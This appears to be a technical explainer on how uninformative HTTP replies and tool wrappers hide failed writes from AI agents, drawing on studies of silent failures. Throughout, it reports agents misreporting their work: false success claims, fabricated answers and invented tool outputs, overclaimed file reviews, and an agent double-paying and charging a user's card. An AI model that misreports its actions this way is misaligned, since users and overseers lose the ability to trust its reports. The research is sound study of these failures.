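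The same researchers asked 13 models to make a git commit whose message contained quotation marks, using a Windows launch method that mishandles them. Every model wrote a correct command. Only one of the 39 runs produced a commit with the intended message, and in 19 of the failed runs the agent reported success.

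## What does "200 OK" from a write endpoint leave unsaid?

Many of an agent's tools call web services over HTTP. Each request has an address and a method. GET reads a record, POST usually creates one, PUT replaces it, PATCH changes part of it, and DELETE removes it. The service replies with a three-digit status code, some headers (short labelled fields) and usually a body. Codes in the 200s mean success, those in the 400s mean something is wrong with the request, and those in the 500s mean the server failed. These codes are more specific than a shell command's exit status, but the success codes still describe the request more than the record it was supposed to change.

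### What the success codes mean

*HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the current HTTP standard (RFC 9110), defines every status code in the 200s to mean that the server "received, understood, and accepted" the request. Four of these codes are common after a write.

| Code | What it tells the client | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 200 OK | The request succeeded | What the record now contains, unless the body includes it |
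| 201 Created | The server created something, and the client has its address | Whether the new record has the requested content |
| 202 Accepted | The server took the request for later processing | Whether the action will happen at all |
| 204 No Content | The server carried out the request and sends no body | What the record now contains |

The body of a 200 reply depends on the request method. It represents the record after a GET, "the status of the action" after a PUT or DELETE, and either that status or the action's results after a POST. A PUT endpoint that returns only `{"status": "ok"}` therefore follows the HTTP standard. A 201 reply at least gives the agent an address where it can read back what the server created. The body of a 201 usually describes what was created, but it doesn't have to.

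The standard describes 202 as "intentionally noncommittal". The server may still refuse the action when it processes the request. HTTP has no way to send a second status code later, so the reply should point to a page where the client can follow the request's progress. Under the rules for DELETE, which parlov docs reproduces, a server should return 202 if the deletion will probably succeed but hasn't happened yet, and 204 or 200 if it has. A tool that reports a 202 as "success" hides from the agent that it needs to wait.

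A 204 makes most sense when a person is watching. The standard's example is the "save" button in a document editor, where the document stays on the screen and the browser is expected to show that the save worked. An agent has no such screen, but it might still learn something from the headers, which can include an ETag, a short identifier for one version of a record. Under the rules for PUT, a server may send an ETag only if it saved the data without changing it. An ETag after a PUT is therefore good evidence that the server stored the data as sent, provided the tool passes the headers to the model.

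Even an accurate success code describes only the moment when the server processed the request. According to *PUT* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the HTTP standard's section on replacing records, a successful PUT suggests that a later GET will return equivalent content but doesn't guarantee it, because another client may change the record in between. The previous version of the standard, quoted in Web Concepts' *HTTP Request Method*, adds that success implies only that the client's intent "was achieved at the time of its processing". On a strict reading, a server that ignores half of a PUT request and returns 200 is misusing the code, but HTTP has no mechanism to detect this because only the server has a record of what it stored.

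Organizations can set stricter rules for their own services. OpenStack, a family of open-source cloud software, has a guideline on OpenDev under which a service that creates a record immediately must return 201 with the new record's address, and should include the record in the response body. For most other successful requests, the guideline calls for only a 200.

### Asking for the stored record

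*Prefer Header for HTTP* (Snell, 2014; RFC 7240) defines an optional header that lets a client state how it would like the server to behave. With `Prefer: return=representation`, the client asks for the current state of the record in the reply, which saves a separate GET. In one of Snell's examples, a client adds a field `a` with the value 1 to a document, and the reply contains `{"a": 1}`. With `Prefer: return=minimal`, the client asks for as little as possible, typically a 204.

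A second pair of preferences covers requests that contain minor errors. With `handling=lenient`, the client asks the server to process such a request if it can still interpret it, and with `handling=strict`, to reject it. Strict handling usually suits an agent better, because the error message lets the model correct its request. Under lenient handling, the server may reinterpret the request without saying so, which gives the model no reason to correct it.

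However, servers may ignore all of these preferences. A server that doesn't recognize a preference must carry on without an error, so it can ignore a request for strict handling without telling the client. A server may list the preferences it followed in a `Preference-Applied` header, but it doesn't have to. The tool's developer also has to add the `Prefer` header to the request, because the model normally controls only the tool's arguments.

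### Why ordinary programs managed with short replies

Snell gives two reasons for minimal replies. They save data on slow mobile connections, and some clients need to know only whether the request succeeded.

The second reason depends on how people write ordinary client programs. A programmer reads the documentation, sends a test request, and checks the result in the service's own interface or database. If a field name is wrong, the missing data shows up at this stage. The finished program then sends the same fields in the same format for years, so one check covers thousands of later calls. But a model composes a new request for each call, using the tool's description and what it has learned about similar services, so nobody has tested that request before.

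A server that ignores fields it doesn't know can accept requests from a newer client that sends extra ones, so the two sides don't have to update on the same day. But this leniency can hide failures from ordinary programs too. When the calendar service renamed `attendees` to `guests`, a conventional client that still sent `attendees` would also have broken without an error.

### Different effects behind the same code

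An ignored field does the most damage when it is the only field in the request. If a PATCH contains a single field and its name is wrong, a lenient server changes nothing and still returns 200. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of commercial web services, sent five endpoints a parameter that was not in the published schema. One rejected it, and the other four ignored it and returned normal results. Five endpoints are too few to estimate a general rate, but they show that a client can't count on an error.

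A server may also accept a field but change its value. Suppose a logging service limits customers on its basic plan to 90 days of logs, and a user asks an agent to keep a project's logs for a year.

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | `PATCH /projects/812` with the body `{"retention_days": 365}` |
| Reply | `200 OK` with the body `{"status": "ok"}` |
| Stored record | `{"id": 812, "retention_days": 90}` |

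A server may clamp a value, which means replacing a number outside the permitted range with the nearest permitted one. Suppose an agent asks a service to keep logs for a year, and the server stores the maximum of 90 days and returns "200 OK". The agent tells the user that the service will keep the logs for a year, and nobody notices the mistake until someone needs a log from four months ago. If the reply had included the stored record, the agent would have seen the 90-day limit. Many changes like this are harmless, such as removing a stray space or putting an email address into lower case. Others only look harmless, as when a server reads "15:00" as universal time instead of the user's local time and stores a valid appointment at the wrong hour.

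An update can also match no records. An endpoint might run the database command `UPDATE customers SET email = 'new@example.com' WHERE id = 4171`. If no customer has that number, the database changes no rows and returns a count of 0, but raises no error. A carefully written endpoint checks the count and returns 404 ("not found"), but one that only catches database errors returns 200. Checking the count doesn't reveal that the agent supplied the wrong customer's number, because one row still changes and the count is 1.

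Some services return 200 and put the error in the body. Services built on GraphQL, a query language for web APIs, commonly do this with a list named `errors`. An endpoint that processes fifty changes in one request may do the same when three of them fail. The error reaches the model only if the tool passes on the body as well as the status code.

### Malformed requests to commercial services

Li and colleagues investigated what determines whether a service rejects a faulty request or silently does something else with it. They started with four calls to a commercial people-search service, all of which returned 200 without an error.

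| Seniority filter | Company-size filter | People found |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | none | 160,884 |

The service recognized vice presidents only as `vp`, so the second call found nobody. In the third call, the size range had a hyphen where the service expected a comma. That call returned 160,884 people, exactly as many as the fourth call, which had no size filter, so the service had evidently discarded the range. This list looks like a valid answer, whereas an empty result might make a careful reader suspicious.

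To test this, the researchers sent three versions of a request: a basic search, the same search with a valid value for one parameter, and the same search with a slightly wrong value that a model might write, such as a synonym, a different separator or a number out of range. They compared the number of results and the identities of the first five. If the wrong value gave the same results as the valid one, the service had treated it as the valid value, and if the results matched the basic search, the service had dropped it. They also ran each basic search twice to check that the results weren't changing on their own.

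They scored 219 altered requests, which covered 71 parameters from 27 vendors. For some parameters, the schema contained a constraint that software can check, such as a list of allowed values or a numeric range. For others, the only guidance was a sentence in the description. Leaving aside the alterations that a service interpreted correctly, the results were:

| Form of the constraint | Altered requests | Silent failures |
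|---|---|---|
| Machine-checkable | 111 | 0 |
| Prose only | 61 | 44 (72%) |

This happened because all the requests went through Monid, a commercial gateway that checks each request against the published schema before forwarding it. Monid's checker produced 110 of the 111 errors in the first row, so those requests never reached the vendor. The checker can enforce a list of allowed values but not a rule written in prose, so requests that broke a prose rule passed through and failed at the vendor.

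This makes the zero almost automatic. It shows what a check in front of a service can achieve, but not that vendors who publish strict schemas also run strict servers, because the bad requests rarely reached those servers. The 44 silent failures are more informative because they reflect the vendors' own behaviour. They may be an undercount, because the researchers excluded 42 parameters that had no visible effect even with a valid value, and a service may have been discarding some of those every time.

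The gateway's error messages were also better, because they named the faulty parameter and listed its allowed values, so a model could correct its next call. All 14 rejections by the vendors themselves read "Invalid input: HTTP 400", so a model would have to guess what to fix.

Li and colleagues are affiliated with the company that operates Monid, which could benefit from their finding that checking requests at a gateway is valuable. They disclose the connection, and they published an identifier for every call so that others can look up the results. They also examined 2,501 public API descriptions unrelated to Monid. Only 15.2% of the 721,320 parameters in them had any constraint that software could check, and 40.1% of the documents stated at least one constraint only in prose. However, only 0.3% of the parameters had a list of allowed values that appeared only in prose, compared with 2.4%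 on Monid. The 72% figure therefore applies to a type of parameter that may be fairly uncommon in public APIs.

Every call in these tests was a read, so the study gives no failure rate for writes. A service may check writes more strictly, because bad data stays in its database. But a write that ignored a field may return only "ok", whereas a search at least returns rows that an agent can inspect.

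### One line of schema

The researchers also gave 12 models search tasks in ordinary English that involved three parameters whose allowed values were described only in prose. The description of one parameter gave just one of its eighteen accepted terms, as an example ("e.g. 'executive'"), and all 88 scored calls with that parameter failed silently. The descriptions of the other two listed every accepted term, and only 9 of 178 calls failed. When the researchers added the first parameter's full list to the schema, none of 89 calls failed. The models came from eight families, so the remedy was to publish the list rather than use a better model.

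The agents rarely recovered from an empty result. In 94 complete runs that ended with one, they tried another filter value in 11 and never found one that worked. One agent tried "engineering" twice, then dropped the filter and received more than 42 million rows. In 41% of the 94 runs, the agent wrongly told the user in its final answer that no such records existed, although some of these answers included a caution.

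In a test on a car-listing service, one parameter's description read "Vehicle condition: used or new", but the service also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When a task asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for used ones in all 23 calls and received 21 plausible rows. In a write, the same substitution would store the wrong condition in a listing. No error message would flag it, and a read-back would match what the model sent, because the model would have changed the user's request before calling the tool. In the test, adding the full list of accepted values to the schema prevented this error as well.

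### How wrappers pass the problem on to agents

An agent usually reaches a web service through a tool whose code makes the HTTP request, and that code can throw away most of the reply. A minimal write tool in Python could consist of these three lines:

```python
reply = requests.patch(url, json=changes)
reply.raise_for_status()
return "Updated successfully"
```

The second line raises an error if the status code is in the 400s or 500s. For any success code, the tool returns the same sentence, whether the response is a 202 for an action that hasn't started, a 200 with an error in its body, or a 200 with the complete stored record. If the last line returned `reply.text` instead, the model would see the response body, which is empty for a 204.

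Thin wrappers around web APIs are common. *DADL* (Dunkel, 2026), which proposes a replacement for them, cites an analysis by Mastouri and colleagues of 116 official MCP servers. It found that 88.6% of the servers relied at least partly on web APIs, and that 92% of their tools did little more than wrap one. What an agent learns from an MCP tool therefore often depends on what an older web service returns. The figures don't show how many wrappers discard the response body, and a thin wrapper that passes it on unchanged may serve an agent well.

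The descriptions of these tools often do little to help the model interpret the reply. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,831 MCP servers and found that 3,093, or about 29%, lacked descriptions of their return values. In 3,449 servers, the descriptions gave parameters the wrong meaning, which makes faulty requests more likely. The paper attributes such gaps to a habit of writing the code first and the description last. The figure of 3,093 doesn't measure how many servers return uninformative values, because a tool without a description may return the full stored record and a well-documented one may return "OK". But if a tool returns "OK" and has no description, the model can't tell whether the service stored the data or only received the request.

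An MCP server sometimes reports success even though its tool has failed. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) sorts 833 confirmed faults from public GitHub discussions into 27 groups. One group, "Tool Result Propagation", covers faults that arise between a tool finishing and its result reaching the model, including false reports of success. The researchers also invited about 1,200 MCP developers to take a survey, and 67% of the 55 who answered had met a fault from this group. That figure is hard to interpret because so few developers answered and because the group also includes missing and badly structured results. The researchers warn that their fault counts describe the discussions they collected and are not estimates of how common each fault is. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati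 and Khomh, 2026), a study of 407 issues from MCP projects, recommends that developers check a server's responses against what it is supposed to return.

Reading the setting back would not have exposed one of the faults that Owotogbe and colleagues collected. In Apache APISIX, software that manages traffic to web APIs, a user set an option to `false` to keep response bodies out of a logging plugin's logs. The bodies kept appearing because a second plugin had the same option set to `true` and the two plugins shared code. An agent that read the first setting back would presumably have seen `false`, and would have had to check the logs to discover the problem.

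Information can also be lost at several points between a database and an agent. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, traced such losses in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for agents. They counted a call as a silent failure if it appeared to succeed but returned information that was incomplete, altered or otherwise insufficient for the task, and nothing alerted the agent or the user to this. Their definition covers more than uninformative return values, since it includes cases where an API lacks a feature altogether.

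The audit confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases on 15 scientific resources, or 46%. The researchers say this rate isn't representative. They chose the resources because there were already signs of possible failures, and a language model then wrote test cases aimed at those suspected flaws. The 46% is therefore closer to the share of suspicions that proved correct. The audit also provides little evidence about false reports of completed writes. The examples it describes are lookups of scientific data, and only four of the issues it recorded fell into the category that covers error handling and false claims of success.

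The audit is more useful for showing where the losses occurred. Of the 91 failures, 52 arose in the API and 25 in the wrapper. In one wrapper failure, the API for a database of bacteria and viruses returned identifiers that other databases also use, but the wrapper removed them before the agent saw the result. The wrapper's developer could fix that by passing the identifiers on. In one API failure, a database of antimicrobial peptides showed each peptide's predicted activity on its website but not in its API, so the wrapper could not have recovered it by handling the reply differently.

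## What do models conclude when a reply does not say what happened?

An uninformative reply does little harm if the model checks what happened. Researchers have tested whether models do this by deliberately breaking tools and comparing how models respond to replies that report the failure and replies that don't. Models usually react to an error message, but they accept many wrong results that come without one. Most of these experiments cover reads, so they are only indirect evidence about writes. Agents also falsely claim success when the replies weren't misleading, and better replies can't prevent that.

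### A calculator with wrong answers

In *Tools Fail*, an early study of the problem, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models 300 arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), each with a calculator's output. In some runs, they changed a digit, the magnitude or the sign of the output without adding an error message. The models often copied the wrong number and invented a justification for it. Their accuracy fell as much as 47% below their accuracy without a calculator.

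A short disclaimer that the tool could be wrong helped the weaker models most. When the models reasoned step by step, the disclaimer raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and GPT-4's from 86% to 89%. Errors were easy to catch here because a model could do the sum itself, whereas an agent that looks up an account balance has nothing to compare the answer with.

### Announced and unannounced failures

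In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran the test on longer tasks, in which the agent carries out a plan while reading each reply. The 24 tasks came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark whose tools are working Python programs for things like file storage, share trading and travel booking. Kraishan tested three pairs of models, from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each pair had a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, and an ordinary one.

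In each of 1,920 trials, the tools either worked normally or failed once, in one of four ways. A timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter each produced an error message. In the fourth kind of failure, the call succeeded but the reply contained a wrong value of the right type, such as a number moved by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing. A language model that was not told whether there had been a fault then judged from the agent's next words whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The table leaves out trials in which the fault never occurred.

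| What happened | Trials | Agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| No fault, and the call succeeded | 306 | 26.8% |
| Wrong value, no error message | 374 | 58.8% |
| Error: renamed parameter | 284 | 91.2% |
| Error: missing tool | 273 | 91.2% |
| Error: timeout | 379 | 91.6% |

Agents noticed the three errors at almost the same rate, even though the errors call for quite different responses. To notice them, an agent only had to read the message, whereas to catch a wrong value it has to compare the value with something it already knows, for instance that a fuel level can't exceed the tank's capacity.

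The 58.8% overstates how often agents detected wrong values, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of the trials where nothing had gone wrong. If they raised false alarms at the same rate in the faulty trials, they detected about 44% of the wrong values and about 88% of the announced errors. These estimates are rough, because the judge agreed with a human on 86% of the trials that both had labelled, and with only 24 tasks the false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 37%.

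The wrong values had little effect on the final state of the files and bookings. Trials with a wrong value ended in the same state as a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, while two fault-free runs matched each other 63.3% of the time. This is mainly because the fault changed the reply but not the action. The harm was in what the agent told the user. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), which copied its faults from real incidents, found something similar. Corrupted values spread to later steps in about one in five of the episodes where the researchers could trace them, and about two thirds of those episodes still passed the benchmark's test. A benchmark that checks only whether the agent completed the task can therefore miss many false beliefs.

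### A success status around unusable data

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) examined what a model tells the user when a tool returns nothing usable. They wrote 1,024 questions about fictional internal systems, such as "what is the balance of this account?", which only a tool could answer. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to call the tool, and every call returned the same unusable reply. The reply's envelope (the status information around the data) contained `status: error` for two types of failure and `status: ok` for the other six.

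The researchers called an answer dishonest if it presented a value that the tool hadn't properly supplied, or if it declined for a false reason, such as an invented privacy policy. On the 688 questions within the tool's declared purpose, 14.1% of answers were dishonest when the prompt instructed the model to base its answer on the tool's value.

| Status in the reply | Failure | Dishonest answers |
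|---|---|---|
| `error` | Server error | 0.0% |
| `error` | Timeout | 0.0% |
| `ok` | Reply cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| `ok` | Empty result | 8.1% |
| `ok` | Required field missing | 14.0% |
| `ok` | Outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| `ok` | Unreadable characters in place of the value | 23.3% |
| `ok` | `[REDACTED]` in place of the value | 45.3% |

Sethi and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the reply signals the failure. A second factor seems to matter too, because their fabrication rates under `status: ok` range from 3.5% to 45.3%. The model did worst when the reply had unusable text in place of the answer, and fairly well when the reply visibly contained no answer. The 45.3% may overstate how often people would be misled, because the researchers counted passing on the unusable text as fabrication. An answer like "The balance is [REDACTED]"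 therefore counts as fabrication, although it would fool few people.

Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87% when a short addition to the prompt required the model to write either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before its answer, and to choose `FAILED` whenever the tool hadn't returned a usable value. An instruction to verify the tool's reply reduced them only to 6.54%. The researchers' explanation is that the model needs a named alternative to answering. They also examined the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks, and none included instructions for what to do when a tool fails.

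The result is impressive, but the test favoured the instruction, which names four of the six kinds of unannounced failure in the benchmark. More importantly, every reply in the benchmark was unusable, so a model that always wrote `FAILED` would have had a perfect score. The experiment therefore can't show how often the instruction would make a model throw away good data.

### Accepting bad data on first contact

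*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents in a purpose-built environment with real files, databases and a local web server. The agents (two sizes of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5) attempted 30 tasks under nine types of fault, for a total of 2,100 runs. They gave the correct answer in 45.6% of runs and failed honestly in 37.1%. In the other 17.3%, they stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact, which the researchers call fabrication.

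Agents fabricated most often, in 38.3% of runs, when a tool returned part of the data as if it were all of it. In one run, the agent added up half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. The agent had correctly added up everything it received, so "fabrication" is a harsh word for this. When the operating system denied access to a file, agents fabricated in 15.3% of runs and admitted failure in 78.1%. The type of fault explained only 6.1% of the variation in fabrication, and the choice of model only 3.8%.

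Agents that retried more often were less likely to make up an answer. For faults that persisted, agents that retried a visibly failing call at most once fabricated an answer in 20.7% of runs, compared with 7.0% for those that retried at least three times. Agents rarely questioned partial or garbled data from the tool. In 554 of 609 runs with such data, they repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in a fabricated answer. Kaynar and colleagues call this "silent ingestion".

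In a more controlled follow-up test, the same agents made the same calls on 27 tasks, and only the content of the faulty reply changed.

| Reply | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| Explicit denial | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Agents gave more correct answers after a denial than after partial data, even though the denial gave them no data. Every task had a second route to the answer, and agents probably looked for it after a denial but saw no reason to when they received half a table.

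### When it helps to tell the model to be careful

The effect of instructions seems to vary across the four experiments. A disclaimer helped with the broken calculator, and the status line helped with unusable lookups. But when Kraishan told two Claude models to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected, detection of wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value. With this instruction, fabrication fell from 15% to 6% when permission was denied, but stayed about the same (38% and 40%) when the data was partial.

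The results are consistent with an instruction helping only when the model can detect the problem. The model can redo a sum, and it can see that `[REDACTED]` isn't a balance, but a table with half its contents missing still looks complete. The calendar service's `{"accepted": true}` also shows no sign of a problem, however carefully the model reads it. A general warning to be careful with tool results is therefore unlikely to help much with uninformative write tools, unless it leads the agent to make another call.

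The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from writing out their reasoning before each action, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. In Kraishan's matched pairs, however, the reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, although they changed their next action more often. The two studies measured different things, because Kaynar's group tested the same agents with and without written reasoning, while Kraishan compared separately trained models and counted a fault as noticed only if the agent mentioned it. A reasoning model that spotted a wrong value and worked around it without saying so would have counted as missing it.

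### How far this carries over to writes

None of these experiments tested a write tool that reported success after changing nothing. Sethi and colleagues used only lookups, and the most damaging faults in Kaynar's environment were incomplete data. Kraishan's tasks included writes, but the fault never affected the write itself.

Still, the tendency to accept a reply without an error message should carry over to writes. It may well be stronger there, because "OK" can't contradict something earlier in the conversation the way a wrong number can. The 58.8% detection rate for wrong values is therefore probably too high for bare acknowledgements, where the rate may be closer to the background rate of 26.8%. The calendar experiment by Xu and colleagues gives some direct evidence. Of 184 runs in which the agent used an outdated field name and made no read-back, 183 failed, while 94 of the 97 with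 a read-back succeeded.

An error message is weaker evidence of failure for a write than for a read. A lookup that returns an error has usually delivered no data, so the agent loses little by believing the error. But a write may have gone through before the error occurred. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers on the payment service Venmo. The first payment went through, but the service returned a 500 error. In one attempt, the agent looked up its payments and saw that the payment had gone through. In another, it assumed that the payment had failed and paid the same person again. The extra $200 emptied the account, so the agent charged the last payment to the user's card. By Kraishan's measure, an agent that treats such an error as a problem has detected the failure, even if it wrongly believes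 that no money was sent.

Writes can also fail silently. *Resilient Write* (2026) describes an April 2026 case in which an agent tried to save a technical report that quoted a partly redacted access key. A safety filter in the tool detected the start of the key and blocked the file, but the agent received no structured error. The agent kept resending the same content, with no limit on the number of attempts.

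### What to print when there is no output

When a command produces no output, the harness designer has to choose what wording to send the model, and two projects chose almost the same sentence. In SWE-agent, the model receives a stock message that its command "ran successfully" without output. The Python tool in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) returned "Code executed successfully with no output".

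Each message reports that there was no output, which the harness can check directly, and that the run succeeded, which it has to infer. SWE-agent's harness infers success from the blank output alone. Suppose an agent runs `test -f report.csv` to check whether a file exists. This command never prints anything, and it returns 1 if the file is missing. A harness that checks only the output would still report that the command ran successfully, and the model could easily take this to mean that the file exists. Roig's tool had a better basis for reporting success, because it sent the message only if the code had raised no error. But code that catches and ignores its own errors can also finish without raising one, even if it hasn't saved anything.

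Roig found the opposite mistake, in which an agent believes that a successful write has failed. One task in his benchmark, KAMI, required the agent to find two words at given positions in a text file, such as the 47th and the 169th, and save them to a new file. Correct code for this doesn't need to print anything, but some models suspected a fault when they saw "no output" and ran the code again, sometimes with added print statements. In some runs the model decided that the Python tool was broken and tried to count the words by reading the text, which never worked. The agent could have corrected its mistake by opening the new file.

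Qwen3 235B, the best model in the benchmark overall, used Python in only 59% of its attempts at this task. It was right in 97.9% of those attempts, so nearly all its failures came from attempts without Python, and it scored 57.9% on the task. Llama 4 Scout, less than half its size, used Python in 84% of attempts and scored 80.0%. We can't attribute the whole gap to the message, because Roig saw the confusion in transcripts but didn't count how often it occurred, and his table lists the larger model's problem as random tool selection.

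A safer message would report what the harness observed and leave out the verdict. For a shell command, it could read:

`Exit status: 0. Standard output: empty. Standard error: empty. File changes: not checked.`

With `test -f` and a missing file, the first field would be 1, and the word "successfully" wouldn't be there to contradict it. For a Python tool, the message also has to explain why the output is blank:

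`The code finished without an exception. It printed nothing. Only text passed to print() appears here.`

This would address the confusion that Roig saw, because it presents blank output as normal. Neither project reported comparing different wordings, so the case for these messages rests on reasoning from two known mistakes. One drawback is that "not checked" may prompt an agent to verify trivial commands. The messages also give the model no information about the file it was trying to change. Yang and colleagues, who built SWE-agent, recommend feedback that gives "substantive information about the current environment state" and the effects of recent actions. No message about empty output, including SWE-agent's, meets that standard.

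### When the agent is at fault

A better reply can't help an agent that never calls the write tool. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani examined runs from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated personal apps for tasks such as payments, music and shopping. At the end of a task, the agent writes `success` or `fail` to a database field, and a program separately checks what changed in the apps. Of the 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status, the agent had written `success` in 1,425 (75.8%).

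Advani trained a simple classifier on the sequence of calls in each run to find what distinguished these runs. The best predictors of false success were repeated reads, such as fetching the same list of payments several times, followed by a declaration that the task was complete, with no call in between that changed anything. Honest failures typically showed repeated attempts to write, such as placing an order two or three times. An agent that made no write call had no write reply to misread, so rewording those replies would not have corrected it.

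The 75.8% covers only failed runs, and only two of the four agent designs, because the other two always wrote `success` when they finished. The models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3, are old. The classifier shows which patterns were typical but doesn't count the runs that contained no write.

Advani's second data set covers newer models and customer-service tasks. False successes made up 616 of its 1,730 failures, or about 6% of all 9,876 runs. They accounted for 13% of failures with GPT-5.2 and 79% with Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Both models worked on the same benchmark with the same tools, so the tools' replies alone are unlikely to explain the difference.

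Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, provide more recent evidence from a setting where the tools worked and the agents had an accurate record of what they had done. They asked 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files, for example in a security audit of a billing service. A file counted as read if the agent had seen at least one line that appeared in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs. They claimed to have reviewed everything in 409 of those runs, didn't mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in only 152. The final reports were misleading in 80.4% of the incomplete reviews.

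Smyth and colleagues designed the reading tasks to demand unusually thorough work, so the rate doesn't apply to agents' work in general. They suspect that training rewards reports that look complete, but they didn't test this. OpenAI has said it trained an earlier model to admit failure on impossible tasks, but the later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs.

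Some agents even report success after an explicit error. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark that puts agents under pressure, describes a run in which GLM 5.3 FlashX received authentication and API errors while handling an Amazon return. The model invented tool outputs and a return number, then reported success. In another run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of mailbox queries, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. Sethi's group measured 0.0% after errors, but their model only had to answer one question and could easily finish by saying that the lookup had failed. An agent under pressure to complete a long task has more to gain from claiming success.

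The harness can also cause a false claim. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) found that agents reported tool results without running any tool in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. The commercial models had 469 runs in which no tool ran. In 462 of these, the model wrote its tool request and its final answer in the same response. The harness prioritized the final answer and never ran the tool, so the answer contained the result the model expected. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs under this harness and in 93.5% with a standard function-calling interface.

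### Telling the causes apart

Benchmark labels don't always show whether the tool or the agent caused a false claim. In *Agent-Diff* (2026), the agent is at fault in two categories, claiming an action that doesn't appear in the record and claiming success despite evidence against it. A third category, for invented states such as saying "the file was created" when it wasn't, could also include agents that believed a false reply. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) found missing, incomplete or misdirected writes in 95.4% of failed runs, but that figure doesn't show what replies the agents had received.

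The record of a run usually contains enough to tell the cases apart.

| What the record shows | Example | Would a more informative write reply help? |
|---|---|---|
| No write call | The read-only runs in AppWorld | No |
| A request that the harness never ran | Gurram's combined responses | No, the harness needs fixing |
| A write call that returned a clear error | The Amazon return in *AgentDecept* | No, the agent already had the evidence |
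| A write call that returned only an acknowledgement | The calendar event with no participants | Yes, if the agent reads it |

In the last case, the agent may be partly at fault. If it had a read tool and didn't use it, either a more informative reply or a call to that tool would have exposed the mistake.

A reply can correct a false belief only if the agent reads it. Gurram also replaced one correct argument in an agent's first call with a wrong one, such as another city or a date 180 days off, and let the agent see the result. When the altered call ran without an error, 71.0% of outcomes were wrong, compared with 26.3% for the same tasks without the change. It was rare for an agent to notice the odd result and repeat the call correctly. Most of these models are old, and the harness didn't show them the tools' schemas.

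Kaynar's experiment varied the reply while keeping the agent and task the same, so it gives the best available estimate of how much the reply contributes to fabrication. Fabrication fell from 35.2% with partial data to 16.0% with an explicit denial. By that measure, the misleading reply accounted for a little over half of the fabrications. The effect varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V4's fabrication rate fell from 25% to zero, while the smallest Llama model's fell only from 37% to 33%.

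## How could a tool describe the change it made?

A write tool can usually return much more than it does. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the calendar service returned `{"accepted": true}` after storing an event with an empty list of participants. Including that list would have made the reply only a few words longer. A developer has to choose which details to include, because each kind corrects only some false beliefs.

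### What a reply can include

| Addition to the reply | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stored object | What the record contains now | What it contained before, and effects elsewhere, such as emails |
| Before-and-after difference | What changed | Anything that should have changed but didn't |
| Count of affected items | Whether the call reached nothing, or far too much | Which items changed, and how |
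| Resolved target | The full path or record name that the tool acted on | What happened to it |
| Ignored or altered inputs | Which parts of the request the tool dropped or adjusted | Wrong inputs that it accepted |
| "Nothing changed" | That the call had no effect | Whether the user already has what they wanted |
| Undo handle | How to reverse the change | Whether anyone needs to |

For a small record, it is usually best to return the stored object, because it can expose mistakes that the developer didn't foresee. The tool must take the values from storage, because an object built from the request would only repeat what the agent sent. Some services return the stored record when a client sends HTTP's `Prefer` header. With other services, the tool can send a read request straight after the write and return the result. OpenAI advises developers to combine functions that a model would always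 call in sequence, and a write followed by a read-back is a good candidate.

To report a difference, the tool has to read the record before the write as well as after it. If someone else edits the record between the two reads, the difference will include their change as if the agent had made it. A database can avoid this by returning the old and new values from the statement that makes the change, which PostgreSQL has supported since version 18.

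A count of changed items is easy to return and catches some serious mistakes. If an agent means to archive twelve finished tasks and the reply is `{"archived": 412}`, its filter was too broad. Zero is harder to interpret. After an update, MySQL by default counts the rows whose values changed, while PostgreSQL counts the rows that matched, including any that already had the new value. If an agent updates a customer's email address and MySQL returns zero, the customer may not exist or may already have had that address. A reply of `{"matched": 1, "changed": 0}` shows that the customer exists and already had the address.

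A tool that returns "nothing changed" also needs to give the reason, since the message could mean that the record was already as the user wanted or that the service ignored the request.

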